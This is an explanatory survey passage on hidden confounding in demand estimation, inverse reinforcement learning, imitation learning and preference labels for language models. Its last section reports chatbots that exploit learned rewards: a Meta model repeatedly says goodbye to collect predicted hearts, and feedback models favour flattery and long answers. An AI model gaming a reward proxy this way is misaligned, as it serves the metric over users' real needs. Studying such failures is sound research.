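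Petrin and Train applied the method to 11,810 American households in 172 markets, which could choose between an antenna, basic cable, premium cable and a satellite dish. The data did not include programme quality. Without correction, the price coefficient was −0.0202 for the poorest of five income groups and positive for the richest three, which included most of the households. The estimates also implied that people disliked having more cable channels. After correction, the poorest group's coefficient was −0.1003, and the estimates implied that every group preferred lower prices and that people liked having more channels.

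Berry and colleagues' method gave −0.0922 on the same data. The agreement suggests that the result doesn't depend on the choice of correction, but both corrections used the same instruments, so it is little evidence that the instruments were sound. The control function is easier to compute and can handle products with few recorded purchases, for which market shares are unreliable.

### When the hidden factor is the weather

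Hidden information about a purchase can be about the buyer's circumstances rather than the product. In Steinhardt's example, shoppers want cold drinks on warm days. If the sales data omit the temperature, it becomes part of ξ, because warm weather raises demand even though the drinks themselves don't change.

How this affects the price weight depends on the seller. A kiosk that charges more in hot weather will sell many drinks at high prices, so its customers will seem not to mind the price. A supermarket might instead lower its prices when demand is high. Bray, Sanders and Stamatopoulos (2024), in *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Cannot Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities*, consider managers who do this at seasonal peaks. An analyst who ignored this habit would credit the discount with sales caused by the season, and would overestimate how sensitive shoppers are to price.

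A change in the cost of aluminium cans could serve as an instrument in both cases, and would correct the model's weight on price. The model still wouldn't capture that people want cold drinks because they feel hot.

Steinhardt mentions timber auctions as a case where mistakes about what buyers want matter more. The designer of a new auction has to know how much bidders value the timber to predict how they will bid under different rules.

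### How instruments fail

An instrument must shift the price, be unrelated to hidden quality, and affect purchases only through the price. Researchers can confirm only the first condition from the data.

A small flaw in an instrument causes a much larger error when the instrument barely moves the price. Suppose the olive oil towns with the freight charge are remote and have fewer shops, which raises the log odds of buying this oil by 0.2. The log odds would then fall by 0.8 instead of 1, and the estimated price weight would be 0.4, close to the true 0.5. But if the charge were only 20 cents, the price would lower the log odds by 0.1 while remoteness raised them by 0.2, and the estimated price weight would be −0.5.

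But an instrument can predict prices well and still be related to how much buyers want the product. *Heterogeneous Diffusion of Electric Vehicles in China* reports that its instruments predict prices far better than the usual threshold requires, and treats this as evidence that they solve the problem, but it is evidence only that they shift the price. Battery prices change over time for the whole country, and buyers' opinions of electric cars may too. The study's other controls may deal with this.

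The television study's main instrument was the average price that the same cable company charged in other markets. This works if those prices reflect shared costs, but not if they reflect a national advertising campaign. Petrin and Train call such instruments controversial. When they used local demographic data instead, the estimated price effect grew stronger, as one would expect if the original instruments were correlated with hidden demand.

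The car instruments are valid only if a car's hidden quality is unrelated to the recorded features of every car on the market. *Nonparametric Identification of Demand without Exogenous Product Characteristics* (Borusyak, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that this condition can fail when firms choose strategically which products to offer. A manufacturer with an unusually stylish design might choose the car's engine and size to match, or avoid the parts of the market where rivals are strong.

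Nobody knows the true price weight for cars, because nobody has randomised their prices, but there is an experiment for groceries. Bray and colleagues worked with a Midwestern chain that set 389,890 random prices for 409 products, such as pasta, cheese and tissues, in 82 stores over 35 weeks. On average, a 1% price rise reduced sales by 0.34%. At 34 other stores, where managers set prices as usual, the same methods gave a reduction of about 2%. Before the experiment, the estimates for the two groups of stores had been fairly close. Bray and colleagues tried several instruments, including wholesale prices, but none eliminated the difference between the experimental and usual-price estimates.

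Here, ordinary price changes made shoppers look too sensitive to price, the opposite of the error in the car data. The timing and promotion of discounts are likelier causes than hidden quality, since a jar of pasta sauce is much the same from week to week.

The experiment also casts doubt on the habit of judging an instrument by how few products have inelastic demand in the resulting estimates. If a real retailer sets prices where demand is inelastic, that test would reject correct estimates. Bray and colleagues suspect that a researcher who found a valid instrument would not have published the results.

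Lars Roemheld doubts the experimental figure in a review quoted in The Unjournal's *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Does Not Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities*. He calculates that, if the figure were right, the chain could have raised prices by 20%, lost about 7% of its sales volume and increased its revenue by about 12%. Grocers usually keep only 2–3% of revenue as profit, so it would be odd for them to pass that up. He suggests that shoppers may not have noticed the random changes, whereas 93% of ordinary price changes were temporary discounts, which stores tend to advertise. A second reviewer argues that sensitivity may vary with the price level, in which case part of the gap comes from an overly rigid model.

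Randomisation prevents confounding, but shoppers may still not notice price changes, so 0.34% may be a fair estimate of how they respond to changes that nobody announces. Goldszmidt, List and Muir (2026) registered a larger trial, *Randomized Pricing and Demand*, that could help to settle the matter. A retailer randomised prices for about 1,900 product lines in 2022, but the registry entry gives no results.

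### Why other values are harder to recover

Even with these difficulties, the price weight is among the easier values to infer. Prices are on record, everyone pays in the same currency, and costs, taxes and exchange rates often move prices for reasons unrelated to the product. It is harder to find something that changes a car's features but not its hidden quality. Berry and colleagues included air conditioning in their model partly as a stand-in for luxury, so its weight doesn't measure how much buyers would pay for air conditioning itself. An instrument for the price wouldn't separate the value of air conditioning from the value of luxury.

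Borusyak and colleagues show that in a market with *J* products, an analyst generally needs 2*J* instruments (*J* for prices and *J* for features) to estimate the effects of both, but only *J* to estimate the average effects of price alone. They also give a way to predict how a price change would affect a particular market, even when firms chose the features with hidden quality in mind. Their method combines a price shock, such as a change in exchange rates, with the products' features, then subtracts the value expected from the features alone, which leaves only the chance part of the shock. The features must also be good indicators of overall demand. The method can't predict the effects of changing the features themselves.

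Even *J* instruments can be hard to find. *Linear Demand Systems are Consistent with Discrete Choice* (2026) cites a warning by Gandhi and Nevo that there may not be enough distinct instruments when demand for each product depends on the price of every other product. Most values have no instrument, and many choices, such as clicks on recommended videos, have no price.

Recording more of what buyers see would help in estimating how they value product features. *From Unstructured Data to Demand Counterfactuals* (2026) aims to include attributes that ordinary product data don't capture, such as visual design and user-friendliness, but it still uses instruments for prices.

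The standard model assumes that buyers know a product's hidden quality when they choose. Zhu (2026), in *Demand Estimation for Rationally Inattentive Consumers*, notes that reliability, durability and the cost of repairs are hard to judge before a purchase. If people buy a car that soon breaks down, the standard model may wrongly imply that they don't care about reliability, when they cared but guessed wrong. In Zhu's alternative, buyers decide how much effort to put into finding out. Applied to sales of canned tuna, this model gave about the same average sensitivity to price as the simple softmax model, but different predictions about what shoppers would do instead when a product's price went up.

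## Experiments that hide information from a learner on purpose

With real records, nobody can be sure what a doctor or shopper knew that the data left out. Researchers can avoid this problem by hiding the information themselves. They take a demonstrator who uses some variable, delete that variable from the learner's data, and compare what the learner does with what it should have done. Most of these tests use simulators, where the demonstrator is another program, but two use real intensive-care records with some variables removed.

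### How much information must be missing?

When doctors give different treatments to patients with identical records, Benac and colleagues assume that the doctors are right and the records are incomplete. Their method, minimum-perturbation IRL, searches for the smallest amount of unrecorded information that would make the doctors' choices optimal.

The method represents the missing information as a set of adjustments to the reward function. Each trajectory, meaning the full series of decisions about one patient or one trip, gets its own set:

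reward = r(x, a) + Σₖ κ(x, μₖ) zₖₐ

Here r(x, a) is a reward function of the recorded situation *x* and the action *a*, shared by everyone. The μₖ are reference points spread over the situations in the data, and κ is 1 at a reference point and falls towards zero away from it. Each z is the extra reward that an action gets near one reference point in this trajectory only. For one patient the z's might favour giving fluids when blood pressure is very low, and for another they might favour waiting. The sum of the absolute values of the z's in each trajectory, averaged over all trajectories, measures how much information is missing.

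The program fits the model in two phases:

1. It sets every z to zero and runs ordinary IRL, which finds the shared reward function that best explains the choices from the recorded information alone.
2. It freezes that reward function and fits the z's, with a penalty on their size. Another penalty keeps the predictions for z = 0 close to those from phase 1, so that any improvement has to come from the adjustments.

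The size penalty is essential. Without it, the adjustments could simply encode everything each person did, which would fit perfectly and reveal nothing.

Benac and colleagues tried the method on three kinds of task. In the navigation tasks, a simulated traveller heads for the centre of a square, then turns left or right depending on a hidden bit that stays fixed for the whole trip. The learner sees only the traveller's position. Longer versions add another turn, which depends on the same bit or a separate one. In the cancer simulator, the expert decides each month whether to give chemotherapy for a brain tumour, and the researchers hide some of the measurements. The last task uses 1,684 real intensive-care stays by patients with low blood pressure. Each hour, the doctors gave fluids, a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure), both or neither.

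| Task | What the learner lacks or sees | Accuracy of ordinary IRL | Accuracy with adjustments | Size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one turn | Lacks one bit | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two turns | Lacks one bit | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two turns | Lacks two bits | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer | Sees all but one tissue measurement | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
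| Cancer | Sees two tissue measurements and the month | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer | Sees only the month | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | Sees all 14 clinical variables and the time | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Sees the time and a few uninformative variables | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Sees only the time | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The navigation figures cover only the places where the traveller has to turn. Elsewhere, ordinary IRL was already right more than 99% of the time. The size of the adjustments depended on the number of hidden bits, as it should, and not on the number of turns. In the cancer simulator, when the learner saw only the month, ordinary IRL did badly around months 3, 9 and 22, and the largest adjustments fell near those months. In intensive care, adding uninformative variables barely changed the size of the adjustments, so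 the measure doesn't just count missing variables.

The rise in accuracy from 63.2% to 89.4% is less impressive than it looks. With 30 reference points and four possible actions, the program has 120 adjustable numbers for each patient, but the average stay contains only about 59 decisions. The penalty keeps most of these numbers small, but accuracy is still measured on the same decisions used to fit them, so it doesn't show how well the method would predict a new patient's treatment. Accuracy is about 90% whether the learner is given every clinical variable or none of them, so the useful result is the size of the fitted numbers.

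The masked versions give a rough scale for judging that size. Hiding all 14 clinical variables raises it from 5.63 to 13.66, an increase of about 8. The 5.63 found with nothing masked is about 70% as large as that increase. If the doctors were making close to optimal decisions, they must have relied heavily on information that the database doesn't contain.

### If the expert simply made mistakes

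That conclusion depends on the doctors having chosen well. Suppose the traveller in the navigation task had no reason to prefer left or right, and tossed a coin on reaching the centre. The recorded trips would look the same, and the program would again report adjustments of about 1.2. A reader would wrongly conclude that the traveller had known something useful.

A doctor who overtreats certain patients out of habit would look like a doctor with one extra piece of information. Haphazard mistakes would make the reported gap larger, because each one needs its own adjustment, if the program can explain it at all. A single hidden fact can explain many decisions about the same patient with only a few adjustments. An erratic doctor could therefore appear to know more than a careful one. Doctors with different goals would also produce adjustments, since an adjustment is a change in what the decision-maker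 in one trajectory is trying to achieve.

The method doesn't use outcomes to separate these cases, and it can't distinguish a confounder such as severity from noise such as the doctor's mood.

The method also does not correct the inferred values. Phase 2 keeps the shared reward function from phase 1, so if hidden severity caused the same kind of error in phase 1 as it did in learner C, the error would remain. A large adjustment is a sign that the records are incomplete. Benac and colleagues suggest collecting better data or treating later analyses with more caution in response.

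### Working out what the expert knew

A learner that can act for itself may be able to discover the hidden variable. Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, give the example of human drivers who slow down after hearing a forecast of ice. A self-driving car without the forecast could infer the ice from how the road feels. But if it learned from the drivers' records that fast driving goes with dry roads, it might also infer from its own speed that there was no ice.

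They illustrate the error with a gambling problem that Ortega and colleagues devised. One of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. An imitator who doesn't know picks a machine at random and loses. The chance that this machine is the best one should fall from 20% to 7.7%:

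0.2 × 0.25 / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.75) = 0.077

But in the expert's records, playing a machine is itself evidence that the machine is good. An imitator that treats its own choice in the same way multiplies in the expert's probabilities as well:

0.2 × 0.25 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.1) = 0.333

After a loss, it has become more confident in the machine, so it tends to keep playing it.

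The remedy is to learn about the hidden variable only from the consequences of actions. The program explores the environment with a policy that has no access to the hidden variable, and trains a network to infer the variable from what happens. It then applies this network to the expert's trajectories and learns what the expert does for each inferred value. When deployed, the program alternates between updating its estimate of the variable and acting as the expert would if the estimate were right.

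In the gambling problem, this program closely matched the ideal imitator, while a standard one repeated its early choices. Vuorio and colleagues also tested it on three simulated control tasks. In one, the expert knew which of two keys fired a lunar lander's left engine and which fired the right, but the imitator didn't. In two of the tasks, the program did as well as a method that could consult the expert throughout training, and in the third it did almost as well. A common form of IRL can in theory solve such problems, but it did worse than the new program in all three tasks and worse than standard imitation in two.

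The method requires the hidden variable to stay fixed during each episode and to influence what happens next. The learner must also be free to explore, which is easy with a simulated spacecraft but in a hospital would mean trying out treatments on patients. Vuorio and colleagues prove that demonstrations alone can be enough, but only if there are infinitely many, each infinitely long and covering every action in every situation.

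### Noise that the expert can't see either

Some hidden factors affect a demonstrator's actions without the demonstrator knowing about them. In an airline example from Shao and colleagues, experts set the profit margin on tickets using what they know about seasons and upcoming events. The final price also reflects fluctuating operating costs that the experts haven't seen. Neither the events nor the costs are in the data. An imitator should try to infer the events, because they were reasons for the experts' decisions, but it should ignore the costs.

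Recent prices contain traces of both. An imitator that predicts each price from the prices just before it will learn to follow the costs as well as the experts' judgement. Shao and colleagues assume that the noise adds to the expert's action, averages zero and lasts for at most *k* steps. Older history then has no connection with the current noise, though it still helps to predict the current situation. This makes it a possible instrument. The program looks for a policy π that satisfies

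E[action now | history up to *k* steps ago] = E[π(history up to now) | history up to *k* steps ago]

The noise drops out of the left-hand side because its average is zero for any older history. The policy can use the whole history, so it can still depend on indirect evidence about the events.

Several programs learned from 40 simulated trajectories of 500 steps each. Standard imitation earned little more than random pricing, and so did a version that used the history but ignored the noise. A method that removed the noise but ignored the events did better, and the full method came closest to the expert. The methods ranked similarly in tests with three simulated robots that had to run at a changing target speed known only to the expert.

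The full method's advantage shrank as the noise lasted longer, because the program had to rely on older, less informative history. When the noise lasted 20 steps, the full method did about as well in the airline task as the method that ignored events. In practice, the duration of the noise generally can't be verified from the data. Shao and colleagues also say the method doesn't suit every field, and mention healthcare, where hidden factors rarely just add to the action.

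### Avoiding actions whose value is in doubt

A more cautious approach is to leave the hidden variable unidentified and avoid decisions that depend on it. Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2024), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, do this for programs that have a known goal and learn from fixed records, as learner A did. Their program trains several models of the data. Each has its own hypothetical hidden variable, and all of them aim to reproduce the recorded decisions and results. If the models disagree about how well an action would work under a new policy, the program marks the action down:

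adjusted value = estimated value − λ × (variance of the models' estimates)

The researchers call this disagreement delphic uncertainty. Like the width of Manski's ranges, it doesn't shrink as more records are added. In a sepsis simulator where the doctor knew whether each patient had diabetes but the records omitted this, the uncertainty rose with the strength of the confounding. It was highest for vasopressors, the only treatment for which diabetes was a confounder.

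Pace and colleagues then deliberately removed variables from real records of more than 33,000 intensive-care stays. They measured confounding by how many times more likely doctors were to choose an action for one value of the removed variable than for another. In the invented hospital, this ratio is 90% to 10%, or 9. The scores below estimate how well patients would do under each policy, and higher is better.

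| Removed variables | Strength of confounding | Standard learner | Copying the doctors | Learner with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 68.2 | 65.4 | 67.6 |
| Surgical status | 3.2 | 67.4 | 64.3 | 66.8 |
| Neurological diagnosis | 29.1 | 59.6 | 61.8 | 65.7 |
| Age | 48.2 | 64.4 | 64.7 | 66.5 |
| All 14 | About 200 | 59.3 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

The penalty made little difference when confounding was weak and helped only partly when it was strong. Removing all 14 variables lowered the standard learner's performance by 8.9 points, and the penalty recovered 2.9 of them. Hiding age lowered performance less than hiding the neurological diagnosis, although age had more influence on the doctors' choices by this measure. This can happen because the drop also depends on how strongly a variable affects the outcome.

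No patients received these treatments. The researchers calculated the scores from the records, using the removed variables to correct for confounding, so the scores can't account for anything missing from the full database. Six clinicians compared the policies blind on simulated patients, and their preferences broadly agreed with the scores.

The penalty can work only if the models' estimates differ in the cases they get wrong. Nobody can train every model that fits the data, and if all the trained ones share an error, their estimates will agree and the program will apply no penalty.

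### When the hidden variable changes

Hidden information can do more harm when its distribution differs between the demonstrations and the setting where the learner is used. In *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021) study a learner that can see the hidden variable in use but learns from demonstrations that omit it.

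Suppose an expert recommends sport to young users and cooking to older ones. In the demonstrations, 70% of users were young, but the learner sees only that 70% of the recommendations were for sport. The learner is then deployed on a site where 30% of users are young. If it assumes that the demonstrations came from a similar site, it can reproduce the 70% figure only by recommending sport to the older users and cooking to the young ones, which makes every recommendation wrong.

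Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the hidden variable affects the rewards but not what happens next. The same demonstrations can then fit two experts, one of whom does as badly as possible by the other's standards. If the hidden variable affects only what happens next, a learner that matches the demonstrations will be optimal even after a shift, provided the demonstrations included every kind of case it will meet.

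The researchers tested the bad case in a simulated recommender system with 20 hidden features for each user. When the users in the demonstrations resembled those in deployment, the imitator reached the best possible score. Its performance fell as the two groups became less alike, and when one was the mirror image of the other, it learned a disastrous policy that was optimal by its own measure. They say that these groups of users weren't necessarily realistic.

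The demonstrations still helped a learner that also received rewards. It could reweight the expert's trajectories to resemble the cases it encountered, and use them to guide its learning from rewards. In four simulated tasks, a robot fed, dressed, bathed or gave a drink to a disabled person. Learning with the demonstrations worked better than learning without them, even when the patients had changed.

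Ordinary testing may not reveal this danger in advance. Tagor and colleagues trained programs to steer a simulated four-legged robot through a maze in the wind. The expert had the robot's true direction, while the learners had a compass that the wind disturbed. As long as the wind kept its original pattern, learners that used the compass did about as well as learners that ignored it, and sometimes better. When the pattern changed, the success rate of all four standard methods fell to 0%. In the medium-sized maze, versions of the same methods that ignored the compass, because the researchers had given them a correct causal diagram, succeeded 74% to 91% of the time, compared with 88% for the expert.

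The contrast was much weaker for a simulated humanoid in a large maze, where the expert succeeded only 7% of the time, compared with 5% for standard imitation and 8% for the best causal methods.

### Causal confusion: when more inputs make things worse

The learners would have done better without the compass. An extra input can hurt a learner even when the learner sees everything that the expert saw. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a program that learns to drive from video. If the video includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes, the program may learn to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the recorded braking very well, but on the road the light stays off until the program brakes, so the program may not brake for a pedestrian. With the dashboard covered, the program has to learn to use the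 view of the road.

In the invented hospital, confounding by indication arises because the data omit the doctors' reason for treating, and recording it would solve the problem. Causal confusion can occur even when the reason is recorded. In the driving example, the video shows the pedestrian but also contains a misleading clue, and recording more could add more such clues. For example, if the hospital's database noted when a nurse had set up a drip for the drug, a program that copied the doctors might learn to treat only patients who already had a drip.

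de Haan and colleagues created the problem by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the inputs of five simple control tasks and video games. The learners then needed many more demonstrations or failed altogether. In the game Pong, the extra input improved the prediction of the expert's moves in new recordings but lowered the score in actual play. They also cite results from Wang and colleagues, who trained programs to drive in a realistic video game. A program that saw the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better than one that didn't, but it drove about half as far (145 units compared with 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions.

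The proposed solution is to train one network that can work with any subset of the inputs, then find the subset that works best. The program either tries different subsets in the environment and compares the total rewards, or asks the expert about situations where the subsets lead to different actions. In two simple tasks, it found the right inputs after a few dozen trials. Asking the expert didn't work in the video games. Both methods require evidence beyond the original demonstrations.

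The same confusion can occur in learned reward functions. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments in which programs learned rewards for three robot tasks from comparisons between pairs of attempts. The programs often rewarded the wrong features, even after many comparisons.

### From planted confounders to real ones

Because the experimenters know what they hid, these tests can show, as ordinary records can't, that a learner can predict an expert's choices well and still fail in use, and that a correction can work when its assumptions hold. But in the simulators, the researchers also made those assumptions true. Vuorio and colleagues kept the hidden variable fixed within each episode, and Shao and colleagues added noise of a known duration. A method needs to succeed under these conditions, but success gives little indication of how it would perform on ordinary records.

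The experimenters chose how strong to make the confounding, so the size of the failures doesn't show how large they would be in practice. Vuorio and colleagues, for instance, added randomness to their tasks so that standard imitators would rely on the expert's actions instead of their consequences.

Removing variables from hospital records is more realistic, because real doctors made the decisions. But somebody thought the removed variables were worth recording and could express them as numbers. A learner may be able to guess some of them from the remaining columns, much as it could partly infer age from kidney function. A doctor's impression that a patient looks ill may be harder to infer from the records. If so, these tests understate the harm done by information that was never recorded.

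Experiments with simulated experts also rarely test the hardest problem with human ones, which is telling hidden knowledge from error. Researchers usually train simulated experts until they are close to optimal, so an odd choice probably reflects hidden knowledge. The doctors in the emergency-department study by Alur and colleagues had useful private knowledge and still made many poor decisions. An experiment could give a simulated expert both a hidden variable and a known error rate, then test whether a method can tell their effects apart.

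Most of these experiments measure how well a learner acts, and none directly tests for learner C's mistake about values. Even Benac and colleagues, who do infer a reward function, report how well it explains the choices, not how close it is to the true one. That comparison would be easy to make in a simulator, because its designers write the true reward function. They could program a doctor who values survival and treats mainly severe cases, delete severity from the records, and check whether IRL gives survival a positive or negative weight.

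## Preference labels used to train language models

The usual way of collecting preference labels mostly avoids confounding by indication. A program samples two responses to the same prompt from a language model, and a hired rater marks the better one. Unlike the doctors in the invented hospital, who chose which patients got the treatment, the rater doesn't choose which responses appear. The differences between the two responses arise by chance before the rater sees either one.

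Comparing two responses also cancels out anything they have in common. Suppose a prompt is so hard that every answer to it disappoints, which lowers all scores by some amount *h*. Under the Bradley-Terry rule,

exp(r₁ − h) / (exp(r₁ − h) + exp(r₂ − h)) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

The difficulty drops out, even if nobody recorded it. It is as if a hospital could give both treatments to the same patient.

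But responses are chosen at random as wholes, so their features can still be correlated. If longer responses also tend to be more accurate, a reward model may learn to reward length even if raters were choosing for accuracy. This is the same causal confusion as in the driving experiments, and it can happen even when there are no hidden variables. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a report on Meta's social chatbots, describes filtering response pairs by their difference in length and number of emojis because of this problem. Confounding by indication returns when people influence what gets rated, for example by writing the prompts, choosing the model or deciding whether to leave feedback.

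### When people choose the text or the model

Organisations hold many records of texts that somebody wrote for a reason. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* discusses the opportunities and risks of training on such records instead of running A/B tests, which show different versions to randomly chosen people and cost much more. It mentions messages meant to help patients keep taking their medication. Suppose nurses send a stern message mainly to patients who have been missing doses. Those patients will probably keep missing more doses than the others, so a program that compares messages by their results will learn to avoid stern wording, even if it works.

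The same problem arises when users can choose between AI models. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, point out that the difficulty of a coding job may affect both which assistant a developer uses and whether the fix works. For example, developers with 500 hard bugs and 500 easy ones might send 80% of the hard bugs but only 20% of the easy ones to the stronger of two models.

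| Model | Hard bugs fixed | Easy bugs fixed | Success rate in the log | Success rate if given every bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 50% | 90% | 58% | 70% |
| Weaker | 30% | 85% | 74% | 57.5% |

The stronger model does better on both kinds of bug but looks worse in the log. Someone who inferred the developers' preferences from these figures would wrongly conclude that developers prefer fixes that fail.

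Language models allow a remedy that hospitals lack, because anyone who has saved a prompt can run a different model on it later. Jin and Syrgkanis combine this with a small experiment:

1. Assign models to some users at random and record how they rate the output.
2. From these ratings, estimate r\*(x, m), the average rating of an output *m* in a context *x*.
3. Run every candidate model on the saved contexts and score the outputs with r\*.

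The estimated value of a model in a given context is then the average of r\*(x, m) over the outputs it produces there. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that this gives the right answer even without the large log of ordinary use, which can only make the estimate more precise. Their proof assumes that the user affects the output only through the saved context. This is reasonable for a single request, but they exclude longer conversations, in which users react to outputs and influence later ones.

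The researchers tested several ways of using the log on summaries of 48 news articles by 20 models. They simulated both the log and the experiment by sampling from the same pool of scored summaries. They measured regret, which is how far the recommended model fell short of the best one on a scale from 0 to 1. With 20 randomised ratings and 2,000 log entries, the randomised ratings alone gave a regret of 0.0170, and the best method that used the log gave 0.0128. With 200 randomised ratings, those ratings alone gave 0.0121, slightly better than the 0.0128 from the best method that used the log. The log on its own also gave 0.0128, so the confounding built into this test did little harm. The test therefore gives stronger evidence that a few hundred randomised ratings can replace thousands of logged ones than it gives that relying on logs is dangerous.

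### Prompts that reflect who wrote them

Even when a program picks the two responses at random, the user may have chosen the prompt. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) define the treatment as the prompt and responses together, and the outcome as the preference label. A reward model has to predict how a person would judge a given response to a given prompt if a system showed it to them, which is a question about an intervention.

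One example of a confounder is a user's expertise, which influences both the questions the user asks and the answers the user likes. Suppose pharmacists ask about drug interactions and like short, technical answers, while most other people ask about headaches and like plain explanations. A reward model trained on everyone's labels will learn to favour technical answers to questions about interactions. If a worried parent asks whether two medicines are safe together, the model will give a poor score to the plain answer the parent needs. The Bradley-Terry rule doesn't cancel this effect, because expertise raises the score of one response and lowers the score of the other.

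Predicting the parent's judgement correctly requires the usual causal assumptions. The recorded label must be the one this person would give to these responses regardless of how the responses came to be shown. There must be no unobserved confounding, so the data must record expertise and anything else that links prompts to tastes. There must also be overlap, which in practice has to hold for the features that matter to people, because almost every text is unique. For example, the data must include some pharmacists who ask about headaches and some parents who ask about drug interactions.

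Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the problem on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. One part contains ordinary requests, for which raters picked the more helpful response. The other contains attempts to provoke the model into harmful responses, for which the labels reflect harmlessness. They gave each simulated user one of these two objectives and used a parameter, ρ, to set how strongly the objective determined the type of prompt the user wrote. They then tested reward models on mismatched cases, such as a user who cares about harmlessness but makes an ordinary request.

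At ρ = 1, where the objective completely determined the kind of prompt, all three reward models scored just below 55% on the mismatched cases, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy improved as the confounding weakened. It also improved when the network had a separate output, or head, for each objective, and when adversarial training discouraged the network from mixing up the objective with the content of the text.

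The models did this badly even though the researchers gave them each user's objective. Strictly speaking, the failure at ρ = 1 comes from a lack of overlap rather than a hidden variable. The training data contained no judgements of ordinary requests by users who cared about harmlessness, and no network design could supply them. When ρ was below 1, the data contained some of these judgements, and the better designs made more use of them. In real data the objective is usually missing too, and a developer can't build a separate head for an unrecorded objective, so neither remedy would work as it stands.

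The extreme setting also resembles the original dataset, which has almost the same gap because Anthropic collected helpfulness and harmlessness labels on different kinds of prompt. A developer could fill this gap fairly cheaply by asking raters to judge some prompts that they would never have written themselves.

### Hearts and goodbyes

The best evidence from deployed assistants comes from Meta, where users can mark a response with a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million of the company's conversations to predict which responses would get a heart. Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of responses, so they raised the share of such responses in the training data to 10%. They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight training gave to predicted hearts, and showed each version to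 random users for at least a million prompts.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes came from the training data, in which responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average response to get a heart. Han and colleagues explain that users often give a heart as a closing note. When a conversation is ending well, the assistant has reason to say goodbye and the user has reason to leave a heart, so goodbyes were credited with hearts that users gave for the conversation. This is the same confounding as in the hospital example, with the sign reversed. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to people who had typed gibberish. In one example, a high-scoring reply to a greeting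 thanked the user for the chat and wished them a wonderful day. Both retrained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

Random exposure makes it possible to check how much the reward model got wrong. Its general prediction that hearts would rise was correct, but the extra goodbyes can explain very little of the rise. Even if each extra goodbye doubled the chance of a heart, the increase in goodbyes from 0.72% to 2.8% of responses would add only about 2% to the total number of hearts. Han and colleagues think a more cheerful tone was the main cause, and hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship.

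It is less clear whether hearts measure what users value. Han and colleagues chose them partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the assistant in their second week. Users whose rate of giving hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying, after adjustment for how many prompts they had sent and how many images they had requested. This comparison could be confounded, because people who already like the product may both give more hearts and come back more often. The fall in the helpfulness score, which was based on hired raters' preferences, suggests that users and raters wanted different things or that hearts record only part of what users want.

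The reward model's predictive accuracy did not reveal the problem with goodbyes. Across ten earlier chatbots, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate at which real users gave hearts. None of those chatbots had been trained on that score, so none had learned to exploit its mistakes.

In their work on Meta's social chatbots, Nie and colleagues found related problems in several kinds of user feedback:

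- Users often skip the thumbs-up when the assistant asks a clarifying question, then give one to the final answer. A model trained on these reactions favours long answers over questions.
- Thumbs-up reactions come mostly at the end of conversations, where flattery is common.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model can predict reactions by recognising the use without judging the response.
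- The models gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns.

Most of these problems arise because a thumbs-up applies to one response, whereas comparing two responses to the same message would hold the user's mood and the type of conversation constant. They also show how a fact outside the transcript, such as whether the chatbot's code ran, can become a confounder even though it can't affect the next response directly. A user whose program has crashed twice may write an irritated message, to which the chatbot apologises, and the user may then give a thumbs-down because the program still doesn't work. Apologies are then correlated with unhappy users in the log, much as treatment is correlated with death when sicker patients are more likely to be treated.

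Nie and colleagues concluded that these models were unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning. A reward model had scored one version of their chatbot higher than its predecessor about 70% of the time, but engagement fell in live tests. They still used two of the feedback models, which predict whether a user will continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, but only to help select training examples. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several user behaviours over different periods instead of a single reaction. Developers could then see which behaviour a chatbot is exploiting and penalise the chatbot for it.

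### Who leaves feedback

Only about 1 in every 1,000 responses got a heart, so who gives one matters a great deal. In *CausalRM*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) try to correct for this when training reward models on clicks, copies and upvotes. They note that people are more likely to leave feedback on responses they feel strongly about. They therefore estimate how likely each response is to receive feedback and weight the recorded feedback by the inverse of that probability, as epidemiologists do to adjust for who receives a treatment.

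CausalRM also corrects for mistaken feedback, by changing the training objective so that errors cancel on average. For example, suppose 5% of dissatisfied users press the upvote by mistake, and 15% of satisfied users press the downvote. If the observed share of upvotes is 61%, the true share of satisfied users is (0.61 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.15), or 70%. The correction depends on accurate estimates of both error rates.

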